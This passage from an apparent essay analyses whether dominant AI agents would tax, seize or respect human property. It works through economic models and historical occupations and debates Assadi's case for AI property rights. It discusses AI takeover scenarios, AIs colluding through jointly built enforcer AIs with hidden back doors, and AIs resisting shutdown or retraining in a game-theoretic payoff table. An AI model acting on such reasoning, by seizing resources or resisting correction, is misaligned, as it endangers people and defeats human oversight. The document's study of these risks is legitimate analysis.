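Seizing everything is worth S now and *s* in every later year:

S + δs / (1 − δ)

Taxing is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δs, which rearranges to:

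δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

The right side is the extra zinc the AI gets this year by seizing instead of taxing. The left side is the drop in its income after a seizure, discounted because it comes a year later. For the town, S is 100, T is 30 and *s* is 5, so the AI taxes if 95δ is at least 70, which requires a discount factor of at least 0.74. Otherwise it seizes everything.

The same inequality applies when people can flee to another AI's area, but *s* is then the amount the local AI can still take after they leave. If so few people can leave that *s* is 20 instead of 5, the AI will hold back only if it is more patient, with a discount factor of at least 0.875.

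Thompson expects AIs to be patient enough, because a program with backup copies has no natural lifespan. But even an AI that lasts forever could lose the town to a rival. Suppose it cares about all future years equally, but each year there is a 30% chance that a rival will take over the town. Next year's zinc is then worth only 0.7 times as much to it as this year's, which is below the 0.74 threshold, so it seizes everything now.

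Olson similarly argues that a king who expects to lose power soon will confiscate any asset worth more than the tax he could collect from it in the time he has left. Subjects therefore had good reason to want their king to live long. Olson adds that war has the same effect when it leaves a ruler unsure which territory he will keep, even if he is confident of ruling somewhere.

Some AI safety researchers suggest designing AIs to care only about the near future, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a shortsighted AI that was already powerful would have no reason to leave people anything. Both views could be right, since a short time horizon might make an AI less likely to gain that much power but more dangerous if it had it.

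The AI's patience also isn't enough if the residents doubt it will last. They will repair their machinery and open new shafts only if they expect the tax to stay at 30%. Thompson suggests that an AI might reassure them by limiting its own power, as some rulers have done, for example with a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share. Olson argues that an absolute ruler's promises are never completely credible, because the ruler could overrule any judge who tried to enforce them. An AI that nobody could stop would have the same problem.

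Even if the AI keeps its promise, the residents are worse off than they would be under trade, because they give up 30 tons a year and get nothing in return.

Thompson also counts slavery as a version of this outcome. An AI that owned people would have a reason to give them food, health care and education if these increased what it could extract from them over time, and to avoid torture that made them less productive. But it would have no reason to feed a pensioner who would never work again, unless neglecting her made her relatives work less.

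### Refusing to produce until the AI pays

In the fourth case, the AI has only one chance to take from humans, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. It has no future income from the town to protect, so Olson's argument doesn't apply. But the AI can't steal zinc that nobody has dug up yet. If people produce only what they need for themselves, an AI that wants more has to pay them in advance.

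The AI will pay the town for zinc in advance if the zinc is worth waiting for. Suppose it could earn 8 now by leaving the town alone, or 10 later by paying in advance. It will pay if it values later gains at 80% or more of immediate ones. Otherwise it will leave the town alone, and the residents will live at subsistence.

Thompson argues that people would keep their side of the deal, because otherwise the AI would take what little they had. This argument leaves out the work they would save by not digging. If digging were hard enough and they had almost nothing to lose, they might accept the advance and do nothing, and an AI that expected this would not offer it.

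In the model, people who are paid in advance do as well as they would from ordinary trade, which is better than they would do under the tax. They can hold out for payment because the AI can't stay and force them to work. Thompson still describes this case as the bleakest of the four.

Thompson takes the idea from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), which studies west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, traveled inland from the coast for ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. They controlled the supply of guns and could choose weak villages to attack. The villagers rarely left home, so they were unlikely to catch robbers who escaped to the coast. Yet by the end of the century, legal exports from the interior through Angola were worth nearly $4 million a year.

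Leeson uses the accounts of about twenty European travelers to explain how this trade survived. Villagers left the rubber and wax uncollected until a trader had paid for them. One traveler, Paul Pogge, reported that traders then had to wait months or years for delivery. Another, Henrique Dias de Carvalho, called credit "indispensable" for anyone trading in the region. The debts also gave caravans a reason to keep the villagers alive and to deter other caravans from robbing them.

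Villagers asked for goods such as alcohol, tobacco and cloth, which they usually used up before the trader could come back and take them. People dealing with an AI would need to be just as careful. The AI couldn't take back electricity or medical care they had already used, but it might be able to empty their bank accounts.

Villagers could not protect people or livestock by leaving them uncollected. When one chief failed to repay a trader called Hassani, Hassani took ten men and ten goats. Villages whose wealth was in slaves and animals were therefore still worth raiding, and impatient caravans raided them.

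According to Leeson, these villages covered some of their losses by charging peaceful caravans a tribute, such as cloth or an ox, before they would trade. If three caravans out of four came to trade and the fourth did 30 worth of damage, a tribute of 10 from each peaceful caravan would cover the loss. This worked only if the village could refuse trade, which some chiefs could do by keeping the only canoe on their side of a river.

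Leeson also finds support in when travelers mentioned credit. They rarely did so in the first half of the century, when slaves were a more important part of the trade. Credit became common in their accounts after Angola banned the slave trade in 1836 and slavery in 1858, as ivory, rubber and wax took over. We would expect this pattern if credit protected only goods that villagers could withhold. But most of Leeson's travelers wrote in the second half of the century, so the lack of earlier mentions is weak evidence. Elephant hunters might also have wanted payment before a long hunt even if they did not fear robbery.

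The terms of trade depended on how many buyers there were. One traveler complained that villagers who dealt constantly with the coast had so much cloth that they refused to sell or charged more than he could afford. Leeson notes that a caravan with no competitors could have left villagers only slightly better off than without trade.

The villagers also benefited from the traders going home. Portugal began taking official control of part of the region in 1895, according to Leeson's 2004 draft of *Trading with Bandits*, though its control may not have been effective until about 1910. A power that stays can tax people or force them to work, so it has less need to pay them in advance.

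### What if the AI can replace the people?

The argument for taxing assumes that what people produce is worth more to the AI than anything else it could make with the same resources. In the town example, *s* is only 5 because the AI relies on discouraged residents to work the mine after it seizes everything, but it could bring in its own machines instead.

Suppose the machines produce 40 tons a year more than they use up. With *s* at 40, the inequality becomes 60δ ≥ 70, so the discount factor would have to be at least about 1.17. It can't be more than 1, so no degree of patience would make taxing the better choice. Thompson rules out this case by assuming that T is larger than *s*, but the result follows from his inequality.

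The table shows what each choice is worth to the AI today, in tons of zinc.

| Discount factor | Tax the town | Seize it and rely on the residents | Seize it and use machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 75 | 108 | 160 |
| 0.8 | 150 | 120 | 260 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 145 | 460 |

Once the AI has the machines, the town is worse off if the AI is more patient. At a discount factor of 0.6, the AI gains 85 tons by seizing the mine instead of taxing it, and at 0.9 it gains 160 tons. The long lifespan that Thompson expects to restrain an AI would then give it more reason to take the mine.

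The AI can gain more by seizing the mine than by taxing it, even if its machines are worse at mining than people are. The residents dig 100 tons of zinc a year and the machines only 40, but the AI keeps all 40 tons and can get at most 30 from the residents in tax. Seizure would also bring in more than the tax if the AI covered the site with data centers worth 40 tons of zinc a year. Taxing can be the better choice only if the tax is worth more than the best use the AI could make of what it seized.

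Thompson expects that it would be, because of comparative advantage. Even an AI that was better at mining might have more valuable uses for its computing power. If running the mine used computing power worth 20 tons a year elsewhere, *s* would fall from 40 to 20, and an AI with a discount factor of at least 0.875 would go back to taxing. But if cheaper chips reduced the value of that computing power to 5 tons, *s* would be 35, and the AI would seize the mine no matter how patient it was. Like Smith's case for human doctors, this reply depends on computing power staying scarce.

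An AI that would replace free taxpayers with machines might also keep people for forced labor. If it could get 60 tons a year from the residents, after subtracting what it used to feed and guard them, it would prefer this to the machines at any discount factor above about 0.67.

Captors gain from keeping slaves only if the slaves produce more than it takes to feed and guard them. Olson points out that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to keep captives, who could not produce enough beyond their own food to justify guarding them. Weaker groups could stay free for this reason, but their low output would not have protected them from a stronger group that wanted their land.

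Thompson briefly considers an AI that doesn't rely on humans for anything, and argues that it would have little reason to steal from them. If its activities harmed them anyway, they might pay it to stop, and the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But such an AI could still want resources that humans own, such as a mine, even if it didn't need human miners. And if humans had nothing it wanted, they couldn't pay it to stop harming them.

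Refusing to work wouldn't help against such an AI either. The villagers' rubber was safe in the forest because the caravans needed someone to collect it, but an AI could take zinc from the ground once it no longer needed people to dig it out.

An AI might therefore tax the town for years while it came to depend less on human workers, then seize the mine once its machines could produce more than the tax brought in. Residents who saw this coming could refuse to build the machines or to teach the AI how to run the mine.

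Thompson treats humanity as a single player that can make such a refusal. Olson's own work on collective action suggests that a small group, such as a village, could realistically refuse together, but not a large population. In a society of a million people, someone who turned down the AI's wages would bear the whole loss from refusing and receive about a millionth of the benefit.

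## What have conquerors done with the people they defeated?

Conquerors whom nobody could drive out have taxed the people they defeated, forced them to work, or pushed them off their land. Writers have disagreed for more than a century about whether any of this makes the conqueror richer.

The British journalist Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest does not enrich the conqueror, because modern wealth rests on credit and contracts that tie countries' economies together. If an invading army emptied the banks of a captured city, lenders would stop lending, the firms that relied on them would fail, and the failures would spread to the invader's own banks. To avoid this, a conqueror has to leave private property alone, so it gains nothing. Angell did not claim that war was impossible, so the world war that began four years later did not refute him.

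His argument leaves out a middle course, in which a conqueror can leave shops and factories with their owners and take a share of the earnings, as Olson's stationary bandit does.

### Does conquest pay?

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman examined whether conquerors profited from five occupations of industrial societies: Germany in Belgium and Luxembourg during the First World War, France and Belgium in Germany's Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, Japan's empire from 1910 to 1945, Germany in western Europe from 1940 to 1944, and the Soviet Union in eastern Europe from 1945 to 1989.

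Liberman defines *cumulativity* as the rate at which a conqueror extracts a captured country's resources divided by the rate at which it mobilizes its own. If a government puts 60% of its own output into a war and gets 30% of a conquered country's output, cumulativity is 50%. Liberman considers 50% a conservative estimate, which would make a conquered country worth half as much as a committed ally of the same size.

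Liberman argues that conquest is profitable if the conqueror is ruthless enough. *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Brooks 1999) notes that he found no significant gain in two cases, Belgium in the First World War and the first phase of the Ruhr occupation, and attributed both to a lack of ruthlessness. Liberman also thinks economic development makes people easier to control, because cameras and databases help the police more than they help rebels, and because people who no longer farm have to work for whoever controls the food.

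These results cover only what happens inside the occupied country. Liberman leaves out the costs of winning the war and of retaliation by other states, and he accepts that conquest usually loses money once those are included. *Vassals can be good for you*, a 1996 review in Times Higher Education, objects that this definition of profit is too narrow, since Germany's conquests provoked a coalition that destroyed it. That criticism is fair for wars between states, but a dominant group of AI agents might have no outside coalition to fear and would then face roughly the choice Liberman studied.

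Brooks points out that Liberman could study only places an invader had subdued. Vietnam, Afghanistan in the 1980s and Britain in the Second World War are missing because their people fought too hard. Countries that gave in quickly were probably easier to exploit afterward, so Liberman's sample makes conquest look more profitable than it is on average.

Brooks also disputes the Soviet case, the only one from after 1945. According to one estimate he cites, the Soviet empire cost up to 3% of Soviet national product in 1980, with nearly two thirds of that spent in eastern Europe. In 1988, a report estimating the subsidy to these allies at $17 billion a year shocked the Soviet premier. Liberman argues that the Soviet Union still gained overall, because its allies spent more than this on armies that added to Soviet power. Brooks doubts that those armies would have helped much in a war, given that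 Soviet troops had invaded Hungary and Czechoslovakia to keep control of those countries.

Brooks argues more broadly that rich countries have become less profitable to conquer because more of their wealth is in people's heads. Skilled workers are the most able to flee. Those who stay are hard to supervise, because an overseer can see whether a miner is digging but not whether an engineer staring out of the window is solving a problem. Close supervision also tends to discourage new ideas, and investors won't pay for risky ones if the conqueror might confiscate the results. A captured factory may make only the transmission of a car whose engine and body come from countries the conqueror doesn't hold. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, its forces searched bank computers in Kuwait City and found that the money had already gone abroad.

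Brooks reached these conclusions by reasoning, not by measuring the profits of recent conquests, and he thinks no single one is decisive. Most of them assume the conqueror needs human minds, which AI agents might not need. Scattered production might hold the agents back for longer, since a captured chip factory is of little use without machines and chemicals from elsewhere.

### What Germany took from France

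France agreed to an armistice with Germany in June 1940, six weeks after the German invasion began, and had to pay for its own occupation. *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2008) describes the payments as one of the largest international transfers in history.

Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* summarizes their figures. France at first paid 400 million francs a day, more than the German authorities could spend. The rate fell to 300 million in 1941 and rose to 500 million by 1943, when the payments equaled 55.5% of French output. In total, France paid 479 billion francs, and the Germans took billions more in loot. By comparison, the reparations Germany paid between 1923 and 1931 totaled 83% of one year's output, or about 9% a year.

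Germany also took 92% of France's oil and conscripted 649,000 civilians to work in German factories. These workers and French prisoners of war together made up about a tenth of the French labor force. Germany took so much food that French adults were left with 1,500 calories a day. People may have eaten somewhat better than official rations suggest, because farmers in occupied countries hid part of what they grew. Scherner and White's *Paying for Hitler's War* cites an estimate that hidden production in the Netherlands came to 20 to 25% of farm output.

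Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006) calculate in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* that France's payments to Germany required the French to consume 16% less for twenty years. That figure excludes the cost of the labor draft and of wage and price controls.

Much of this taking looked like ordinary buying. Occhino and colleagues quote a French writer's remark that the Germans took nothing by force and bought everything correctly, but with money they had stolen from the French. A farmer who sold a pig to a German officer may have been free to refuse, which would make the sale a trade, but the officer's francs came from the French treasury, so France as a whole received nothing for the pig.

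In the Second World War, money from abroad covered a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs, according to Scherner and White. France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark delivered only about a tenth. Denmark's economy was also advanced, and Scherner and White attribute such differences to politics.

### Why leave a government in place?

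Germany left much of the work of exploiting France to the French government, headed by Marshal Philippe Pétain. Until 1943, fewer than 40,000 German occupation officers, about one for every thousand inhabitants, ran the whole country. They were too old or unfit for other duty. French officials already knew who owned what and how to tax it. Pétain was a hero of the First World War, and according to Occhino and colleagues, Germany kept him in office because he kept the population passive.

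The Vichy government gave Germany more money and workers than the armistice required. In 1941, its leaders expected Britain to surrender soon and hoped to win France a better position in a German-ruled Europe. Occhino and colleagues conclude that France's payments to Germany were probably the most a conqueror can extract while leaving a state intact.

The arrangement protected people only as long as Germany wanted them alive. With the help of French police, Germany deported about 75,000 Jews from France and killed most of them.

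Other conquerors have also found it easier to govern through people who were already in charge. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, gives several examples in the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. After conquering Mexico, Spain made members of the Aztec royal family Spanish nobles because this made the country easier to run. Assadi uses such cases to argue that conquerors rarely take everything. The Aztec royal family did keep some of its property, but most of the people of central Mexico died over the following century, mainly from smallpox and other European diseases. Spanish demands for labor made the losses worse.

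Assadi makes the same argument about India. In *The case for AI property rights*, he writes that the British did not confiscate all property there and that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. In the interview, he gives the example of Hyderabad, whose rulers lost their position to independent India, not to Britain.

In India, princes went on ruling about two fifths of the country under British supervision, but their security was partly due to the threat of revolt. In the decade before 1857, Britain annexed several Indian states, some of them because the ruler had died without a son. After the great rebellion of 1857, the British Crown promised to respect the princes' rights.

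The princes' titles are also weak evidence of how other Indians fared. In 1770, a famine killed a large part of the population of Bengal, which the East India Company controlled. Warren Hastings, the Company's governor, reported in 1772 that at least a third of the inhabitants had died but that the Company had collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768. The Company had left landholders in place to collect its taxes, and it kept collecting them during the famine.

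### Conquerors who wanted workers

Britain wanted revenue and trade from India, and it could get them only if Indians kept working. In Assadi's account, after the Mongols conquered northern China, some of them wanted to kill the inhabitants and turn the farmland into pasture. But an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded the ruler that he would get more by leaving the farmers where they were and taxing them.

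Assadi credits this story to *The Secret History of the Mongols*, but it comes from Chinese biographies of Yelü, which praise him and may exaggerate how close the Mongols came to killing the farmers and turning their land into pasture. If the story is accurate, the farmers survived because their taxes were worth more to the Mongols than the pasture would have been.

Some rulers have gone beyond taxing people and stopped them from leaving. The economist Evsey Domar proposed in 1970 that this is most likely where land is plentiful and workers are scarce. Suppose anyone can clear unclaimed land and grow 100 bushels of grain a year. A landowner has to pay a farmhand about 100 bushels to stay, which is everything the farmhand grows, so the landowner earns nothing unless he can stop the farmhand from leaving. If every field already has an owner, farmhands must compete for work, and wages might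 fall to 40 bushels. The landowner can then keep the other 60 without forcing anyone to stay.

Domar's main example was Russia. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, the state gained vast areas of land to the south and east. Peasants could move there, so the government tied them to their landlords.

England is the best-known evidence against Domar's idea that scarce labor and plentiful land lead to serfdom. The Black Death killed at least a third of the population in the late 1340s, which made workers scarce and land plentiful. Landlords tried to hold down wages and keep their serfs, but serfdom disappeared over the next two centuries. Domar recognized the problem and thought the outcome also depended on whether the government was willing and able to enforce serfdom. Scarcity also helps workers escape, because other landlords are keen to hire them without asking where they came from.

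The landlords Domar described had more land than they could use and too few people to work it. AI agents that could copy themselves would be in the opposite position, so if Domar was right, they would have little reason to enslave anyone.

### Conquerors who wanted land

British settlers in Tasmania, who began arriving in 1803, wanted land for farming and grazing sheep. Britain sent them convicts to do the work, so the settlers had little use for the labor of the island's Aboriginal people.

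Assadi calls Tasmania the most plausible case he knows of in which taking everything was in the conqueror's interest. He stresses that the Tasmanians, after about ten thousand years of isolation, had some of the simplest technology of any people in modern times and had never shared a system of property with the settlers. He also writes that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with.

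The history of the war casts doubt on this last claim. As sheep farming spread in the 1820s, Aboriginal fighters killed about 200 colonists. In 1830, Governor George Arthur sent more than 2,000 soldiers, settlers and convicts in a long line across the settled districts to drive them out, but the line captured only two people. George Augustus Robinson, a builder employed by the government, had more success by talking. He traveled the island with Aboriginal companions and persuaded most of the survivors to stop fighting.

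The historian Henry Reynolds argues that these survivors thought they had made an agreement with the government, and that the government then broke it. Arthur came to think that failing to make a treaty at the start had been a fatal mistake. Negotiation was therefore possible, but the Tasmanians could not make the government keep its word once they had stopped fighting. Indigenous nations in California faced the same commitment problem in the 1850s.

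The colonial government sent about 200 Aboriginal Tasmanians to a settlement on Flinders Island, where most died, largely from lung diseases. When the settlement closed in 1847, only 47 were left. Aboriginal Tasmanians have survived, in large part as descendants of women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands.

Assadi suggests that conquerors take more when the gap in ability is larger. Tasmania fits that pattern, but it also fits the idea that conquerors remove people whose work they don't need. Northern Australia helps separate the two explanations. The difference in technology between settlers and Aboriginal people was also very large there, but cattle ranchers had no convict labor and few other workers. They took the land and killed many of its inhabitants, but kept many others as stockmen and servants, often for little more than food and clothing.

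When a ruling required ranchers to pay Aboriginal stockmen equal wages from 1968, many owners dismissed them and made their families leave. Trucks, fences and helicopters had already reduced the number of workers a ranch needed. The families had been able to live on their ancestors' land only while the ranchers wanted their labor.

### When gain was not the main motive

In the Second World War, Germany wanted French factories to keep producing, but it wanted much of eastern Europe as farmland for German settlers. Wilson Quarterly notes that the Nazis exploited the conquered Slavic countries more ruthlessly than France and intended to eradicate them.

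This brutality did not make the east more profitable than the west. According to Times Higher Education's review, Liberman found that each western European contributed far more to the German war economy than each Pole, Russian or Yugoslav. Western Europe's economies were already more productive, so the comparison doesn't show how much more Germany could have got from the east by treating people better.

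Germany's treatment of Soviet prisoners of war is a clearer example. About two million had died in captivity by early 1942, mostly from hunger, cold and disease, while German industry was short of workers. Gain played some part, because German planners wanted the food for their own army and people. But under Nazi ideology the prisoners' lives were worth nothing, and the government made serious use of the survivors as workers only after most of the prisoners had died.

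Assadi argues that a conqueror who only wanted farmland could have bought it, but Hitler also wanted the people living there dead. He expects AI agents to be less prone to this kind of hatred. If he is right, one of the main causes of past exterminations would be missing. But settlers took Tasmania without an ideology of extermination, and AI agents could also take land from humans because they had a better use for it.

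Human conquerors also had more use for the people they defeated than AI agents might, because they could not manufacture workers. Even in Tasmania, where convicts made Aboriginal labor unnecessary, the convicts had to eat and took months to arrive by ship. The settlers also used the land they took to raise sheep and grow wheat, so it could still feed people, unlike a field covered with solar panels.

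## Would AIs respect human property in order to protect their own?

The Tasmanians had never lived under the same law as the settlers who took their land, but AI agents might start out under human law, with bank accounts and contracts protected by the same courts that protect human property. Several writers think this would give the agents a reason to leave human property alone even if they could easily take it.

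### A country to retire in

*Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009) compares deciding what robots to build with choosing a country to live in. People who had to emigrate would want a country that paid well for their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. They would not look for one with short, sickly inhabitants, or study how its citizens answer surveys about their values. Retirees would care less about wages, but they would still want low prices and protection from theft.

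Hanson thinks that as long as robots are not much more capable than people, people should want law-abiding robots to be as able as possible, because able robots make productive partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, people will have few skills to sell and will depend on what they own. They could still live comfortably on this "retirement income" if robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves.

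Most of the argument depends on that condition. A retiree abroad is safe because the courts that protect her savings also protect the locals' savings, and the locals would not want to lose those courts. Hanson does not explain why robots would keep humans under the same law once humans were no longer useful to them. Assadi tries to supply a reason by arguing for AI property rights.

### Why don't the other states seize Alaska?

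Assadi argues that the rest of the United States does not take everything in Alaska mainly because every other owner in the country would fear losing their own property next, and partly because other Americans care about Alaskans. Property in Alaska, excluding the federal government's, is worth roughly $1 trillion. The law forbids taking it, but the other 49 states could amend the Constitution to allow it, and Alaska could not win a war against them.

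This fear would make the takers' property less secure. It would also leave them less to buy, because people stop working and investing if they expect to lose the results. Divided among the other 340 million or so Americans, $1 trillion is about $3,000 each. Those Americans already own well over $100 trillion, so a 1% fall in the value of their wealth would cost them more than they had taken.

The same comparison works for AI agents. Suppose the agents own 90% of all property and humans own 10%. If the agents seize the human share and the total value of property then falls by more than 10%, they end up poorer. If humans own only 1%, the agents lose if the total falls by more than 1%. But if humans own 80%, the agents gain unless the total falls by more than 80%. Fear of being dispossessed next therefore protects humans best once AIs own nearly everything. Assadi expects that to happen eventually,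 because AIs will earn more than people and invest what they earn.

His main historical evidence is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalized industry and requisitioned peasants' crops from 1918 to 1921. He says in his AXRP interview that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the policy can't have caused all of this. And the Bolsheviks took from the people who grew the grain and ran the factories, so the episode is a poor guide to what would happen if AIs took property from humans who produced nothing.

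Assadi calls secure property a *focal point*, meaning a solution that people settle on because each expects the others to. For example, two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the main clock without having agreed to. In the same way, owners leave one another's property alone because they expect the same in return. They need not like, fear or trade with each other. A group that wanted to exclude some owners would have to agree on whom to exclude, and then convince everyone else that no more owners would be excluded later.

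Assadi also argues that humans do not respect property by instinct. Many hunter-gatherer bands required a skilled hunter to share his kill, and some murdered hunters who kept refusing. He infers that large societies protect property because it helps strangers coordinate, which AIs would need to do even if they lacked human instincts.

### Who would fear being next?

If humans no longer worked, dispossessing them would not reduce output. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested that AIs could protect the property of everyone who was useful and take from everyone else. Under that rule, a useful AI would not have to fear losing its own property.

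Assadi answered by imagining three types of AI, A, B and C, each more able than the last and all more able than humans. A types do useful work for now, but newer AIs will one day make them obsolete, leaving them with savings but nothing to sell, like the humans. An A type that foresees this has a reason to oppose any rule that lets others take property from the useless.

C types might have no such fear. Assadi thought they could still worry about a "general strike", in which weaker AIs that expected to be dispossessed next refused to work for the same pay. Filan replied that if C types already did 60% of the work, they could kill the weaker AIs and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might wreck the computers first. He added that the economy may always need small, cheap models for repetitive work, so anyone who destroyed those models would have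 to build more.

All of this assumes that newer AIs will keep replacing older ones for a long time. If developers could keep upgrading A types, these AIs would never need to retire alongside humans. Assadi responds that upgrades might keep humans useful too. Filan expects AIs to be easier to upgrade, because engineers can design them for it but can't design existing humans from scratch.

The way people treat animals is evidence against the argument. Filan pointed out that people could fear that AIs will treat humans the way humans treat pigs, but they still eat pigs. Assadi replied that animals kill one another, so people who eat them are not breaking a rule that the animals keep. He also noted that most people have never considered how future AIs might judge them, whereas AIs will know from the start that newer AIs are coming. But people who work on AI risk have considered it, and by Filan's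 estimate most of them still eat meat.

Respect for property might also collapse after a single violation. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of taking something from humans, and that once one did, the others would have less reason to hold back. With 200 such AIs deciding independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one takes something. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AIs might police one another, since a thief would endanger them all. But they would do this only if they saw taking from humans as theft.

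### Where Assadi thinks the argument fails

Assadi names three rules that could replace the present system. Property could be reserved for a single AI, for AIs with superhuman skill at coordination, or for all AIs.

A single AI that could do everything for itself would not need to reassure anyone by respecting human property. Assadi thinks this would take a sudden, self-reinforcing jump in ability, and he puts the chance of one at 5 to 10%. His estimate depends on *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. He thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has been above 1 in recent years. He expects it to be lower during such a jump, because AIs would be improving too fast for anyone to build many more chips or collect much new data.

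AIs that coordinated perfectly would not need property rights either. Assadi doubts that any AIs will, because private information and commitment problems can prevent even fully rational agents from coordinating perfectly. Two AIs could show each other the numbers that make up their neural networks, but those numbers are hard to interpret, even for the AIs themselves. They could jointly build a third AI, which he calls a "treaty bot", to enforce their agreements, but one of them might hide a back door in it.

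He also doesn't think a large gap in skill would be enough to put humans in danger. Amazon uses contracts and software that a man selling ice cream on the beach may never understand, but it doesn't take his ice cream. This comparison leaves out the state, which is stronger than Amazon and would punish it for stealing. No human government could punish a dominant group of AI agents, so humans' safety would depend on other AIs.

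Assadi observes that most divisions between groups never lead to war, so the division between AIs and humans may not either. Future conflicts might instead set one mixed group of humans and AIs against another. He thinks denying AIs rights is the surest way to make them see humans as the enemy. In 1804, for example, after the slave revolution in Haiti, its ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French who remained there.

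### Taking eggs from a hen

Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares think AIs would find it easy to treat human property differently from their own. On the page *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that two AIs could agree not to touch each other's things without also agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans. Other AIs would not see an AI that took from humans as a thief, just as someone who watches a man take eggs from his own hen does not conclude that he will steal from his neighbors.

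If this is right, Assadi's argument fails at its central step, because a seizure frightens only those who can imagine being the next victim. But the comparison with hens may go too far, because a farmer will never become a hen, while an AI about to become obsolete could soon be much like a human who lives on savings.

The supplement adds that AIs may be able to find out whether others will steal by inspecting one another's minds, redesigning themselves so that others can check them, or supervising the construction of a third AI that both sides trust. Humans could not join such a deal, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one built to cheat them. The third AI is much like Assadi's treaty bot, so the disagreement is about how well it would work. Two AIs of similar ability would probably be good at finding each other's back doors. Weaker AIs might not be, which would give them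 the same reason as humans to prefer ordinary law.

The supplement also imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. Nobody could say when or how the human residents would take over, but they very probably would. They would lose nothing by ignoring the mice's property rights, because their own rights don't depend on them. Assadi claims that AIs' property rights would depend on those of humans, so the example persuades only someone who already doubts this.

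AIs that made the laws might not need to single out humans to dispossess them. An AI that covered its land with data centers could easily pay a steep land tax, but a woman who grew her own food on hers could not. She would have to give up her land, even though the tax applied to everyone. An AI would have a reason to vote against such a tax only if it expected to live on idle assets one day.

### Secure property alongside slavery

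American history shows that property can stay secure for one group while the law denies it to another. Slavery lasted for more than two centuries in what became the United States, and by 1860 nearly four million people were enslaved. They could not legally own property or make contracts. White Americans bought land, borrowed against it and sued one another in courts that worked well enough for the economy to grow quickly. Few of them feared losing their own rights, because the law drew the line by race.

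The line could also move to exclude someone who already owned property. Anthony Johnson arrived in Virginia as a captive in 1621, gained his freedom and acquired a farm. In 1670, after his death, a court ruled that land he had owned in Virginia belonged to the Crown because a Black man was an alien. Johnson had lived under the same law as his white neighbors for decades. His case is evidence against Assadi's argument that humans would fare better than the Tasmanians partly because they and the AIs would share a legal system from the beginning.

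The forced removal of the Cherokee also did little to alarm other landowners. Assadi argues that it was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because it gave Indigenous nations farther west less reason to trust American offers, which made later wars worse. But it was other Indigenous nations that lost trust in the United States, while settlers went on buying land from one another.

One reply is that a coalition's members can dispute whom it excludes. Kidnappers sold free Black people into slavery, and from 1850 federal law required Northerners to help capture people who had escaped. The states fought over where slavery could spread, and slaveholders finally lost a war and their most valuable property, mostly without compensation. Alliances also form across the most visible differences between groups. In the Second World War, Germany fought Britain and allied with Japan. AIs that considered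 excluding humans would have to ask whether older models, or models from a particular company, would be excluded next, and some might do better by siding with humans. But the dispute over slavery took generations to free anyone, so it did little for most enslaved people.

The Portuguese Inquisition provides evidence for both sides. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites a historian's account of how the Inquisition made its victims surrender all their assets and often pursued rich merchants of Jewish descent. Anyone who had lent money to an imprisoned merchant lost it, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. The damage spread much as Assadi would predict, because lenders could not tell who would be next. The lost business did not stop the Inquisition, which went on for more than two centuries.

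### How small trades could replace a fight

Salib and Goldstein consider AIs of roughly human ability whose goals conflict with people's. Under current law, a company owns its AI and may shut it down or retrain it. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company will want the replacement. The AI then has a reason to resist, and the company, backed by the state, has a reason to act first.

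The table gives illustrative payoffs, with the humans' payoff first. Attacking an AI can mean shutting it down or retraining it, as well as physically destroying it.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the AIs leave humans alone, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for the AIs. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both held back. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Other payoffs in the same order would give the same result.

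Humans and AIs can't rely on a peace treaty, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as companies already can. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing time. If the buyer refused to provide the computing time, the AI could sue, and the claim would be small enough for an ordinary court to handle. Property rights would let the AI keep what it earned. The right to sue for injuries would stop people from threatening to delete it instead of making it an offer.

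Each trade in the model is worth 3 to each side. An attacker could still gain 5,000, but the attack would end all future trade, so both sides do better by trading if they expect at least 1,667 trades.

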